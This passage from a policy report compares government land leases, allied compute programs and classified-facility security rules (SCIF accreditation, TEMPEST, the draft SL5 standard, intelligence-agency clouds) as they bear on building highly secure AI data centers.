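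The Army has not announced what share of the machines it will get, but a rough calculation suggests that even a small share would be worth a lot compared with the land. On Epoch AI's figures, a one-gigawatt data center costs its owner about $8.5 billion a year, so one percent of its computing costs about $85 million a year, or about $61,000 for each of the 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss. Desert land would normally rent for far less, probably. But land where a company can build a large data center quickly is worth much more than ordinary desert, and the Army should presumably charge for that.

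Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen worried that the companies would get a "sweetheart deal" at the public's expense. The Army answered that the companies take all the financial risk, while the Army gets computing without paying for it directly. Both could be right, since the Army might avoid a large bill and still charge too little for the land. Nobody outside the negotiations can judge this until the Army publishes the size of its share and how it valued the land.

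How the leases define that share matters even more over 50 years. A data center's owner will have to replace its chips many times in that period, generally with much more powerful ones. If the Army negotiates a percentage of whatever machines are on the site, its computing will grow as the owner upgrades, whereas a fixed amount based on the chips of 2027 could be almost worthless within a couple of decades.

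Biden's order would have given the government a way to access the models that companies developed on its land. The Army will get machines on which it can run its own software, but it will presumably have to buy a licence, like any other customer, to use a commercial tenant's model.

The Army will need to protect whatever it runs on its share of the machines, and it may impose the kind of security rules that come with federal service contracts. Those rules would protect Army data but would not necessarily apply to the machines that commercial customers use in the next building, so sharing a site with the Army would not guarantee military-grade protection for an AI developer's weights.

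The remaining terms are closer to those of an ordinary lease. According to Doran and colleagues, the Army can inspect the site, and the developer has to restore the land when the lease ends. Private landlords usually ask for less inspection and less restoration.

### Idaho, Savannah River and Paducah

At Idaho National Laboratory, the Energy Department prefers rent in cash, though it lets applicants offer services as part of the payment. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a lease in three periods. The company gets 6 to 18 months to arrange permits and finance, then one to two years to build, then an initial operating period of ten years or more. The department would consider renewals after a formal review. It expects the same periods at Oak Ridge.

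The ten-year first term is short compared with the Army's 50 years and half as long as OpenAI's 20-year commitment at Portsmouth. A site developer in Idaho that wanted a similar tenant would therefore need a longer first term or a firm right to renew. Chips wear out or become obsolete well within ten years, so the length of the lease matters mainly to whoever pays for the buildings and power plants.

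The Department of Energy's four solicitations share many terms, according to *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, a comparison by the law firm Perkins Coie. The department offers the land "as is", which can be a burden on former nuclear sites. Tenants must arrange their own grid connections, and the department does not promise to buy computing or power from them.

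The differences Perkins Coie describes are mostly about property. Savannah River has more than 3,100 acres of suitable land, of which the department expected to lease 250 to 450. Paducah has about 785 acres available, and the department can also use a 1993 law there that lets it lease out land it no longer needs at sites it is closing. NNSA did not describe the security evaluations that a lease at Savannah River must pass when it announced its choice of developer for the site. They could be demanding, since the site is part of the nuclear weapons complex.

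Signed leases may differ considerably from all of these solicitations. At Oak Ridge, the department reserved the right to amend or waive its terms, and it left the grounds for termination and the tenant's reporting duties to be set in the lease. It planned to negotiate from a non-binding term sheet and hoped to finish within 90 days of the bid deadline. Perkins Coie doubted whether developers would find the published terms commercially acceptable, and a developer with other sites to choose from could push for changes, especially to the clause on keeping buildings without payment. The department could also ask for more, such as a specific standard of protection for model weights in the security plan, without a new executive order.

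## What are allied governments offering AI companies?

While US agencies mainly offer AI companies land, allied governments rely more on faster grid connections, cheaper electricity, subsidies and time on public supercomputers. These supercomputers are far too small for frontier training, and companies have yet to build most of the larger private sites that the governments want. The governments say they mostly want economic growth and less dependence on American companies. Security conditions matter most in the Gulf, where the US government sets them for data centers on foreign territory.

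### Culham

The closest British equivalent to the Energy Department's leases is at Culham, an Oxfordshire research campus run by the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), the public body for fusion research. UKAEA owns the freehold. In January 2025 the government made Culham its first AI Growth Zone, an area where data center builders get help with planning permission and electricity.

The following month, UKAEA's *Mission Led AI Data Centre and a Strategic Investment Partnership Funder* (2025), a notice to investors, offered about ten acres with roughly 100 megawatts of power. Private investors would fund the data center, and UKAEA expected up to 20 megawatts, or equivalent services, to be available for fusion and other research. Unlike the US Army, UKAEA has named the share it wants, which is up to a fifth of the site's power.

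Culham has power to spare because the Joint European Torus, a large fusion experiment, has closed. The experiment used electricity in short bursts, but a data center needs it day and night. In a 2024 notice, UKAEA put the available supply at 575 megawatts at peak but only 144 megawatts continuously. By August 2025, UKAEA was considering a larger data center of up to 500 megawatts, according to its *STRIDE Expression of Interest* (2025). That would be only 40% of what the computing hardware at Colossus 2 draws now, and the original 100 megawatts would be 8%.

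The land at Culham is inside what UKAEA calls "a secure, patrolled fence", and tall trees hide it from outside. This is better physical protection than the Energy Department offers at Oak Ridge, where both plots are outside the laboratory's fence. But UKAEA also wants Culham to become a busy technology park, so the fence would not keep out people who work for neighbouring companies.

UKAEA has published little about security inside the building. In its August invitation, it asked bidders about their experience of providing "enhanced levels of security suitable for UK government missions", including the protection of intellectual property. This was one of many items about bidders' records and did not set a security standard for the new site. UKAEA could still set one when it negotiates with an investor.

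The data center was still a proposal on November 30, 2026, according to Oxford Clarion's *Oxfordshire welcomes its new AI overlords* (2026). Planning data also suggest slow progress. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* reports that South Oxfordshire granted one relevant planning permission in 2025, down from five in 2024 and eight in 2023. These are small numbers, and developers may be preparing projects they have not yet submitted.

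The first machine for the zone, Sunrise, is much smaller and comes from the government. UKAEA's *£45 million for UK's first AI supercomputer to accelerate fusion energy* describes it as a 1.4-megawatt supercomputer for fusion research. UKAEA aimed to have it running in June 2026, but Culham Campus' *60 years of fusion at Culham* gives October as the start date. UKAEA, the University of Cambridge and several technology companies are working together to build and operate it.

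UKAEA also hopes to link Sunrise to a computer at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory in the United States. In UKAEA's *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic* (2026), a Princeton scientist says the goal is to "let models and experiments move freely between the two systems". Such a link suits shared fusion research, but a developer trying to reach RAND's SL5 would want an air gap.

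### The other growth zones

Britain had five growth zones by November 2026, including four in north-east England, north Wales, south Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland. Each is meant to be able to support more than 500 megawatts of data centers, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). The whole country has about 2,000 megawatts today.

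A growth zone doesn't have to be on public land. In the south Wales zone, the cloud company Nebius has agreed to install machines at a Newport campus owned by a private company, Vantage Data Centers. Data Centre Review calls this the zone's first commercial commitment to computing capacity.

The UK government mainly offers AI Growth Zones help with electricity. Its policy paper *Delivering AI Growth Zones* estimates that its measures could cut the wait for power by up to five years and save a 500-megawatt data center up to £80 million a year on its bills. The shorter wait is probably worth much more. On Epoch AI's figures, a data center of that size costs its owner about $350 million a month, so leaving finished machines without power for a month would cost more than the discount saves in a year. British electricity would still be expensive with the discount. Clark and colleagues cite the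 think tank Social Market Foundation's finding that powering a data center costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States.

OpenAI was going to be one of the best-known users of new British data centers. It announced Stargate UK with Nvidia and the British cloud company Nscale in September 2025, but the partners paused the project in April 2026. A Guardian investigation found that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before the announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026). An earlier investigation had found that the intended site of a supercomputer was a scaffolding yard with no sign of construction. A minister later told Parliament that the AI growth zones did not depend on any one investor and could attract £28 billion, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones*.

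Britain's largest planned AI supercomputer is small by American standards. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reports that a private start-up plans to expand its data center from 50 to 90 megawatts, but might not get enough power until the 2030s.

### Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is Britain's most powerful public computer. The government pays for it and the university operates it. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips and uses less than five megawatts, according to the design paper *Isambard-AI* (2024). Colossus 2's computing hardware draws about 250 times as much power, and the gap in computing capacity is probably wider because newer chips do more computing per watt.

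The Isambard-AI supercomputer is part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a government program for researchers and small or medium-sized companies. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* says projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. Start-ups backed by Sovereign AI, the government's £500 million investment fund, can get up to one million chip-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

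The largest award listed in Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* is 1.4 million chip-hours over 6 or 12 months, equal to the whole machine for about eleven days. That is generous for a university team, but the hardware at Colossus 2 uses as much electricity in about an hour as the entire award would.

*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes an official evaluation that found the program successful but also found signs that demand was reaching the program's limits. Isambard-AI fell from eleventh to fifteenth in a world ranking of supercomputers within a year. The government plans to make the program twenty times larger by 2030, and *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (Blackman, 2026) reports a plan for a separate £750 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. But even twenty machines like Isambard-AI would use less than 100 megawatts, under a tenth of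 what Colossus 2 draws.

Isambard-AI's designers had to let academics log in through their own institutions while also meeting the stricter security requirements of the government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024) describes how they separated the parts of the system used for logging in, management and computing. They also adopted "zero trust", in which a system checks each user and request instead of trusting everyone on its network. This design suits a computer shared by hundreds of projects, but a company with very valuable weights would want far fewer users.

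### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union already has 19 "AI factories", centers built around public supercomputers mainly for researchers, start-ups and smaller companies. On July 30, 2026, the European Commission invited companies to bid for contracts to build seven much larger "gigafactories". Each would have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, about 18 times as many as Isambard-AI has.

The European Commission is offering €10 billion for seven AI gigafactories and hopes private investors will add €20 billion, according to *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026), an Associated Press report. Only about €1 billion of the €30 billion total was firmly committed when bidding opened, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026). The Commission wants the sites running by mid-2028, according to *7 „gigafabrici"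 de AI de ultimă generație* (Andrei Stan, 2026).

The budget looks small next to what American companies spend. The €30 billion is about $34 billion at the exchange rate McNeil used, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 alone in August 2026. Split across seven sites, it would buy about 110 megawatts of server power for each at Epoch AI's typical cost per gigawatt. That is less than 3% of the roughly four gigawatts that the largest site would have by mid-2028 if the current trend continues.

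In February 2025 EDF, France's state-owned electricity company, invited data center companies to build on four sites on its land, which it said had about two gigawatts of grid connections in total. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, is also a partner in a planned 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris, along with the French AI developer Mistral, Nvidia and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi. The partners announced the campus in May 2025 and expected to open it in 2028. Of the European projects here, it has the best chance of hosting frontier training because it would be larger than Colossus 2 is now, though probably much smaller than the largest data center by the time it opened.

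Japan and Canada have smaller public programs. Japan's national institute for industrial research opened a computer called ABCI 3.0 in January 2025, with 6,128 Nvidia chips that companies and researchers can pay to use. In 2024, Canada set aside C$2 billion for AI computing, divided among public supercomputers, support for private data centers and help for companies buying computing time.

The table compares the British and EU programs.

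| Program | Land and machines | Size | Intended users | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | Public money; University of Bristol operates it | 5,448 chips, under 5 MW | UK researchers and smaller companies | Running, close to capacity |
| Sunrise at Culham | UKAEA land, government-funded machine | 1.4 MW | Fusion researchers and their industry partners | Due to start in October |
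| Culham data center | UKAEA land, private investment | 100 MW, possibly up to 500 MW | Commercial customers, with up to 20 MW for research | Proposal |
| Other UK growth zones | Land varies; mainly private investment | Meant to support over 500 MW each | Commercial customers | Uneven progress; first capacity deal in south Wales |
| EU AI factories | Mainly public | 19 sites of varying size | Researchers, start-ups, smaller companies | Existing network |
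| EU gigafactories | Winning bidders, with public funding | Seven sites, at least 100,000 chips each | European companies and researchers | Bidding opened in July |

Smaller sites are still useful for training specialised models, adapting existing ones and serving users. But a company could not train a frontier model on any single machine in the table in late 2026.

### Growth, self-reliance or protection?

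British ministers present the growth zones mainly as a way to attract investment. In November 2025 the government promised 3,450 local jobs from the zone in north Wales, along with planning reforms and cheaper power, according to the statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). Ministers mention national security more when discussing the Sovereign AI fund, which aims to keep important AI companies in Britain.

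The government has treated data centers as critical national infrastructure since September 2024, but it has not used the growth zones to ask for stronger protection of AI models. In October 2026 it published a voluntary "covenant" that offers large projects quicker grid connections if they meet certain tests. According to Clark and colleagues, the tests cover benefits to local communities, including environmental standards and investment in skills. The government could presumably add a security test, and developers would have a strong reason to meet it.

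The EU's main aim is self-reliance. In a June 2026 report to the European Parliament, quoted by McNeil, the Commission warned that dependence on foreign cloud companies exposes data to "third-country access" and could interrupt services. The five largest cloud providers in Europe are all American. The Commission therefore worries about what American companies and their government could lawfully see or switch off, while RAND's scale deals with theft. A European-owned data center could help with the Commission's concern and still be easy for a foreign intelligence agency to break into.

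It wouldn't make Europe fully self-reliant either, because the gigafactories' chips will still come from American companies. The United States could restrict future supplies, as it already does for some other countries.

### The Gulf campuses

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that is meant to reach five gigawatts, about four times what the hardware at Colossus 2 draws now. G42, an Emirati AI company chaired by the country's national security adviser, is building it. One gigawatt is for Stargate UAE, a cluster that OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle are to operate. The first 200 megawatts, which were due in 2026, are too little for a leading training site, but the full campus would be large enough.

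G42 needs the US government's permission to fill the campus with American chips, because exporting the best ones to the Emirates requires a licence. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, though the detailed terms of export licences are normally confidential. Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024 also came with a security agreement, which the US and Emirati governments supported.

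The United States therefore has a say in security at sites where it owns neither the land nor the machines. It can refuse to license the next shipment of chips if a company breaks the rules. This is a strong incentive to comply, but it weakens once a campus has all the chips it needs. The Emirati government still controls the police and soldiers around the buildings, so American officials would depend on its cooperation for inspections or in an emergency.

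The publicly stated conditions also focus on the chips. US officials wanted above all to prevent companies from passing the chips to China or letting Chinese organisations use them. A data center could account for every chip and still lose a model's weights to a hacker or a bribed employee, so OpenAI would need further protection before it trained its best models there.

Companies in Britain and most of the EU generally don't need a US licence to buy the same chips, unless their parent company is in a country such as China. The US government therefore has less opportunity to set security terms for their data centers, so host governments are mostly responsible for doing so.

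## How are data centers for military and intelligence secrets built and approved?

Over decades, the US government has developed rules for keeping secrets in buildings and on computers, and security researchers have borrowed heavily from them in their work on AI. If a company wants to build a hall of AI chips where models will analyse secret intelligence reports, an intelligence agency has to approve the room, and officials then have to approve the computers in it.

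### Approval for the room

The company needs a government sponsor before it builds the hall, usually an agency that has given it a contract, according to Adamo Security's *An overview of what's required for the construction of a SCIF*. The sponsor has to show that the company needs classified information, and it also advises on the design. A SCIF, or sensitive compartmented information facility, is a room for intelligence secrets. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence set uniform standards for all SCIFs in *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 705, partly so that agencies could use one another's facilities.

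Thiergart and colleagues summarise the directive's requirements, on which they based the building rules in their draft SL5 standard. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, and sound insulation must stop people outside from overhearing conversations. Alarms must cover every entrance and detect movement inside. Guards must respond within 15 minutes if staff lock all secret material in approved containers when they leave, or within 5 minutes if they don't. Running servers can't be locked in containers, so an AI hall would presumably need the five-minute response. On a site as remote as Dugway, that means paying for guards close by.

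Computers can also leak secrets through the faint radio waves they give off and the small fluctuations they cause in their power supply, both of which depend partly on the data being processed. A spy with a sensitive receiver nearby may be able to recover some of that data, even through solid walls. The government calls protection against these leaks TEMPEST. The main measures are metal shielding, equipment that filters the power supply, and a ban on wireless devices.

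Government engineers call cables that carry unencrypted secrets "red" and all other cables "black". They keep the two apart because a signal in a red cable can leak into a nearby black one and travel out of the building. If a red cable has to leave the protected area, the company runs it through a hardened, alarmed conduit to prevent tapping. Data going to another site normally passes through an encryption device certified by the National Security Agency, so a spy who taps the line outside gets only scrambled data.

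The people inside are the remaining risk, so the government investigates employees before it grants them security clearances, looking for debts, foreign ties and other signs that someone could pressure or bribe them. Visitors without the right clearance need an escort to make sure they don't plant a device or copy anything. Once an agency has inspected the finished room and its procedures, an official can accredit the room. If accreditation later ends, ODNI's *ICS 705-2* refers officials to the technical specifications for clearing the room of secrets.

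### Approval for the computers

An accredited room doesn't stop a hacker who comes in over the network, so the computers need their own approval. For this, agencies choose security controls from a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One control requires two people to approve a dangerous command, so that a corrupt administrator can't run it alone.

If the company wants to sell cloud computing to the military, the security controls it needs depend on the service's "impact level". The *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, from the Defense Department's information technology agency (DISA), bases the level on how sensitive the information is and how much harm a breach could do. Level 5 is for the most sensitive unclassified information, and level 6, the highest, is for information classified up to Secret. The scale doesn't cover Top Secret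 material or the intelligence that SCIFs protect, so a hall that handled both military and intelligence secrets would need more than a level 6 approval.

Coalfire's *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6* explains that a level 6 provider must use dedicated machines for classified work at every location. This prevents an ordinary customer from attacking secret data through shared hardware. The *SL5 Control Catalog* describes level 6 as the strictest FedRAMP requirements for civilian agencies plus rules for national security systems and classified information. According to the security assessor Schellman, the Defense Department can itself also try to break into a level 6 service.

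Approval has two stages because DoD's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) separates the risk of the cloud service from the risk of what a customer does with it. The department first gives the provider a provisional authorization. Each military customer then needs an authorization to operate for its own system, which is a senior official's written decision to accept whatever risk remains after testing. An official who needs a system urgently may approve it despite known weaknesses, so an authorization doesn't prove that the system could withstand the strongest attackers.

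A secret network still needs software updates and new data from outside. The company can bring these in through a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction. If results have to go to a less secret network, a "guard" checks each file against set rules, and a person may review it too. These measures are meant to block malicious software and prevent secrets from leaking. According to the NIST catalogue, the most advanced guards are generally not available off the shelf.

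### Where AI halls don't fit the rules

The physical rules get much harder to follow in a hall that uses hundreds of megawatts. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the company has to carry out through the shielding. An open metal pipe lets through radio waves shorter than about 1.7 times its width. The specification that Thiergart and colleagues use for shielded racks covers frequencies up to 10 gigahertz and requires the shield to cut a signal's power ten-billion-fold. At 10 gigahertz, the waves are 3 centimetres long, so an opening wider than about 1.8 centimetres could leak. Builders can fit air ducts with honeycombs of narrow metal tubes, but these slow the air down. Water absorbs radio waves well at the highest frequencies but less well at lower ones, so engineers would have to test the coolant pipes.

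Maintenance is another difficulty. Hardware in a large AI data center fails every day and sometimes every hour, according to the NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). In a classified hall, each repair could mean escorting a visitor and inspecting a new part. The company probably couldn't send a broken part back to the manufacturer if the part's memory might still hold secrets.

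The replacement parts are themselves a risk. Guo and Tomlinson describe a concentrated, poorly secured global supply chain. Companies make and package most AI chips in Taiwan, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that moving supply chains to the United States would take years. A spy who altered a chip during manufacturing could get around every other protection in the building. Inspectors can X-ray samples and test whether security features work, but they can't realistically examine every circuit of every chip.

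Standard network monitoring doesn't work well either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of frontier training. Security teams usually watch the traffic entering and leaving a data center, but most of the traffic in a training cluster moves between chips, often too fast to inspect. Developers also save frequent checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model, so that they can resume after a failure. A thief could steal any of these checkpoints, but the standards include little about protecting them.

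The biggest gap in the rules is that they normally don't cover a company's model weights, because the government can classify information only if it owns, produces or controls it. A company that only wants to protect its own model therefore has no obvious way to get a sponsor, an accredited room or government clearances for its staff. It also can't buy NSA-certified encryption devices, and the Pentagon's program of trusted chip suppliers is open only to government contractors.

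A company could put a copy of its model in a classified cloud, where the weights would get much the same protection as the secrets stored there. But a spy could steal the same weights from the ordinary data center where the company trained the model, so protecting them properly would require similar rules everywhere they are kept. RAND has described several ways to certify a developer's security, including enforceable government standards for high-risk developers, a government program that authorizes developers for federal work, and an industry body that certifies its members.

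### New standards since the AI Action Plan

The White House recognised part of this problem in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers", as quoted in ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025). The White House told the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to develop these standards with industry.

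NIST and CAISI published Guo and Tomlinson's draft a year later and took comments until September 25, 2026. The draft analyzes threats and makes some basic recommendations, such as checking every user and device continuously, logging how people use models, and requiring a person to approve critical actions. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to a related project, so it covers little of what Directive 705 regulates. Guo and Tomlinson also conclude that AI data centers still lack established security standards of their own.

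The eventual guidelines may be fairly modest. Guo and Tomlinson plan to build on NIST's existing controls for supercomputers. NIST developed that set by starting from its "moderate" baseline and adapting 60 controls, whereas Impact Level 6 starts from a high baseline. If the AI guidelines also start from the moderate baseline, a company could follow them fully and still be far from SL5.

NIST's agenda for a July workshop includes talks on stricter options: a CAISI framework for an AI data center standard, a RAND standard for SL3, and the draft SL5 standard (NIST, 2026). The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies may do some of their own work in classified documents, so the public drafts could understate the government's progress.

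### What an SL5 facility would require

Thiergart and colleagues' version of the government's rules is looser in some places and stricter in others.

| | Government secrets | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules protect | Classified information | Weights and other secrets that the company designates |
| Who accredits the room | A government official | The company's security chief or site security manager |
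| Who can enter without an escort | People with the right government clearance | People with the highest level of private vetting, always at least two together |
| Encryption between sites | Usually an NSA-certified device | Two commercial devices in a row, from different suppliers |
| Which traffic needs protected cables outside the room | Unencrypted secrets | Everything from the enclave that holds the weights, even if encrypted |

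The draft explicitly leaves open whether a company gains any meaningful assurance by accrediting itself. Its escort rule would also be hard to follow when hardware fails daily, because even employees at the second-highest level of vetting need an escort from the highest level. A company would have to vet many maintenance workers to the highest level or use its most trusted employees as escorts.

The slow link out of the weight enclave slows theft of the weights even if nobody notices it. The draft lets each company set the link's speed. If the weights take up two terabytes and a company wants copying them to take ten years, the link could carry about 6,300 bytes a second, or roughly 1,000 words of plain text. A thief might compress the weights, so a cautious company would set the limit lower. A thousand words a second is plenty for a small team reading a model's answers, but thousands of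 AI agents doing research would produce far more. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the models' intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the results.

Each enclave also has to be in a single facility, and the company can move large amounts of data between enclaves only on encrypted drives. These rules conflict with the current trend of training one model across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links distant data centers with dedicated fiber to do this. A developer that had to train at SL5 would probably need one very large site, which makes big campuses like Portsmouth more attractive.

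Current AI chips don't meet the draft's requirements either. The draft requires chips that can protect a model even if an attacker controls the server or gets hold of the hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial chipmakers don't design for physical attacks. Manufacturers have to add such features before they finalise a chip's design, so companies need to request them years in advance.

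A facility that only runs finished models is much easier to secure. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents an SL5 design for such a facility, with data diodes, fixed software and very limited physical access. RAND thinks a company could build it today with proven technology. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible for models that interact with the internet, but the new design greatly restricts connections. These restrictions make it useful mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An earlier set of RAND slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), goes further, describing delayed, intermittent service with no networking at all. An intelligence agency might tolerate that for its most sensitive questions, but it would not work for a company with millions of chatbot users.

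Estimates of the cost of full SL5 are very rough. In his proposal for the think tank IFP, Nevo recommends a feasibility study, followed by small pilots that run finished models, and then full-scale facilities that would need "tens of billions in funding". An ordinary one-gigawatt data center already costs about $44 billion by Epoch AI's figures, so it's unclear from Nevo's figure how much the security would add. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that each extra layer of protection costs much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to the country rather than the company, and suggests that the government share the cost.

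The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that starting a year late costs even a 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. How long SL5 would delay a project depends mostly on when the company starts planning for it. The six-month switch that Thiergart and colleagues aim for is realistic only if the company has already prepared its building and ordered suitable chips. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* similarly argues that building in security from the start is simpler, cheaper and sometimes the only option. OpenAI expects its first 800 megawatts at Portsmouth in 2028, so if it wants any of those buildings to be capable of SL5, it and SB Energy need to settle the design very soon.

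## What do the intelligence agencies' commercial clouds show?

Since 2014, a private company has run computers that hold top-secret US intelligence, which is the closest precedent for a company running heavily protected AI computing under government rules. But the intelligence agencies bought these clouds to protect their own data, and the company they hired already had a finished product and knew how to run it.

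### The CIA's copy of Amazon's cloud

In June 2012 the Central Intelligence Agency invited bids for a cloud that all the intelligence agencies could use. It wanted an established provider to build a copy of its own public cloud, which federal judge Wheeler called a "custom clone" in *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States* (2013). The provider would install the copy on government premises and operate it, according to *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office.

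The CIA chose Amazon in February 2013 and set a limit of $600 million for the first four or five years. The CIA evaluated Amazon's bid at $148 million. IBM bid $65 million, which the CIA raised to $94 million because it thought IBM had misread one of the pricing exercises. The evaluators preferred Amazon's technology and rated IBM's proposal high-risk, partly because IBM's cloud didn't seem able to add machines automatically when an agency's own software needed them. The CIA scored security as pass or fail, so bidders gained nothing by exceeding the minimum.

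IBM protested, and GAO upheld two of its complaints. One was about how the CIA had compared prices. The other was that the CIA had let Amazon narrow a clause in which the winner promised to try to keep all the software it supplied free of viruses, so that it covered only software Amazon itself developed and provided. Amazon then went to court, and in October Judge Wheeler let the contract go ahead, ruling that IBM never had a chance of winning and that the virus clause was redundant. IBM gave up its appeal soon afterwards, according to Business Insider's *IBM Has Stopped Fighting Amazon's $600 Million Cloud Deal With The CIA*.

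In 2014, Amazon opened its first top-secret "region", a group of data centers that it runs as a separate system. Amazon describes it as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. The company added a region for Secret data in 2017 and has since opened a second region at each level.

The original $600 million contract was small by the standards of frontier AI. By Epoch AI's figures, it would cover the costs of a one-gigawatt data center for less than four weeks.

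### From one supplier to several

The CIA signed a successor contract with five companies in November 2020. They compete for orders from 17 agencies over 15 years, according to Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020). The CIA said in a 2019 briefing that the total could reach "tens of billions" of dollars, but it has never published a ceiling. It also would not confirm which companies had won, according to Bloomberg Government's *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal*.

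When the agencies signed five companies, more than seven years after Amazon won the first contract, Amazon was still the only one with all the necessary security approvals. The agencies therefore could not use all five clouds immediately. A competitor has to hire cleared staff and pay for accredited buildings before it can earn anything from this work, which gives the first supplier a long head start.

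The Defense Department also first sought a single supplier. It awarded a $10 billion contract called JEDI to Microsoft, then cancelled it after a long legal fight with Amazon. The replacement, awarded in December 2022, has four suppliers and a shared ceiling of $9 billion (Axelrod, *Alphabet, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon to Build Pentagon Cloud*). It covers unclassified, secret and top-secret data (Copp and O'Brien, 2022). The Navy placed orders with all four companies in June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Navy's Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders*).

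| Contract | Buyer | Suppliers | Value | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial Cloud Services (C2S), 2013 | CIA, for the intelligence agencies | Amazon | Up to $600 million in the first period | Up to nine or ten years |
| Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), 2020 | CIA, for the intelligence agencies | Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle | "Tens of billions", no published ceiling | 15 years |
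| Joint Warfighter Cloud Capability (JWCC), 2022 | Defense Department | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Up to $9 billion, shared | Three years, plus two optional years |

### Who can touch the machines?

Under the 2013 contract, the CIA bought services from a price list, so Amazon presumably still owned the machines, although they were on government premises. In the basic service, Amazon managed the servers, storage, networking, and the software that lets several users share a server, while the agencies managed the operating systems and everything that ran on them. The agencies could also buy a fuller service in which they managed only their own applications and data.

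Amazon's employees therefore maintain the machines that hold the secrets, and need security clearances to do so. When Amazon opened a Secret region to defence contractors in July 2026, the contractors still needed cleared staff and approved facilities, according to Mitchell (2026), in *AWS launches Secret-West cloud for defence contractors*. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, argues that clearance now constrains such projects more than the supply of chips does.

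A 2025 case involving less sensitive systems shows how access rules can fail. Journalists discovered that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department clouds that held sensitive but unclassified data. Because those engineers could not have direct access, cleared Americans known as "digital escorts" entered commands for them. Some of the escorts lacked the technical skill to recognise a harmful command. Microsoft ended the practice after the story came out, but the department had approved the service, and its reviews had not stopped the practice. In an AI hall where hardware fails every day, escorts would be watching repairs constantly and would need to understand them.

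Software updates are slower in an air-gapped region because a provider normally writes and tests a new version on its ordinary systems, then has to move it across through controlled transfers and inspections. Providers publish few details of this process. Starting from a copy of a public cloud helps a great deal, because millions of ordinary customers will have found many of the bugs before the software reaches the air-gapped region.

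The government keeps checking operators after it approves them. Companies that sell cloud services to the Defense Department must report the results of regular vulnerability scans and have an independent assessment every year. The CIA says little about its own checks. No breach of Amazon's top-secret regions is publicly known, but this is fairly weak evidence that they are secure, because the CIA would be unlikely to announce one.

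### Frontier models on secret networks

Intelligence agencies began by running models that companies had trained elsewhere. In May 2024 Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4, then more than a year old, on an air-gapped top-secret cloud after about eighteen months of work. The model could read an agency's files but didn't learn from them.

The Pentagon then tried to bring in more AI developers, making awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). But its classified systems still relied on Anthropic's models in early 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over terms of use and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Under Secretary Emil Michael later said that depending on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any developer might fall behind. In September,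 he estimated that the military had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other models and would finish that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Replacing one supplier's models therefore took roughly seven months, even with strong pressure from senior leaders.

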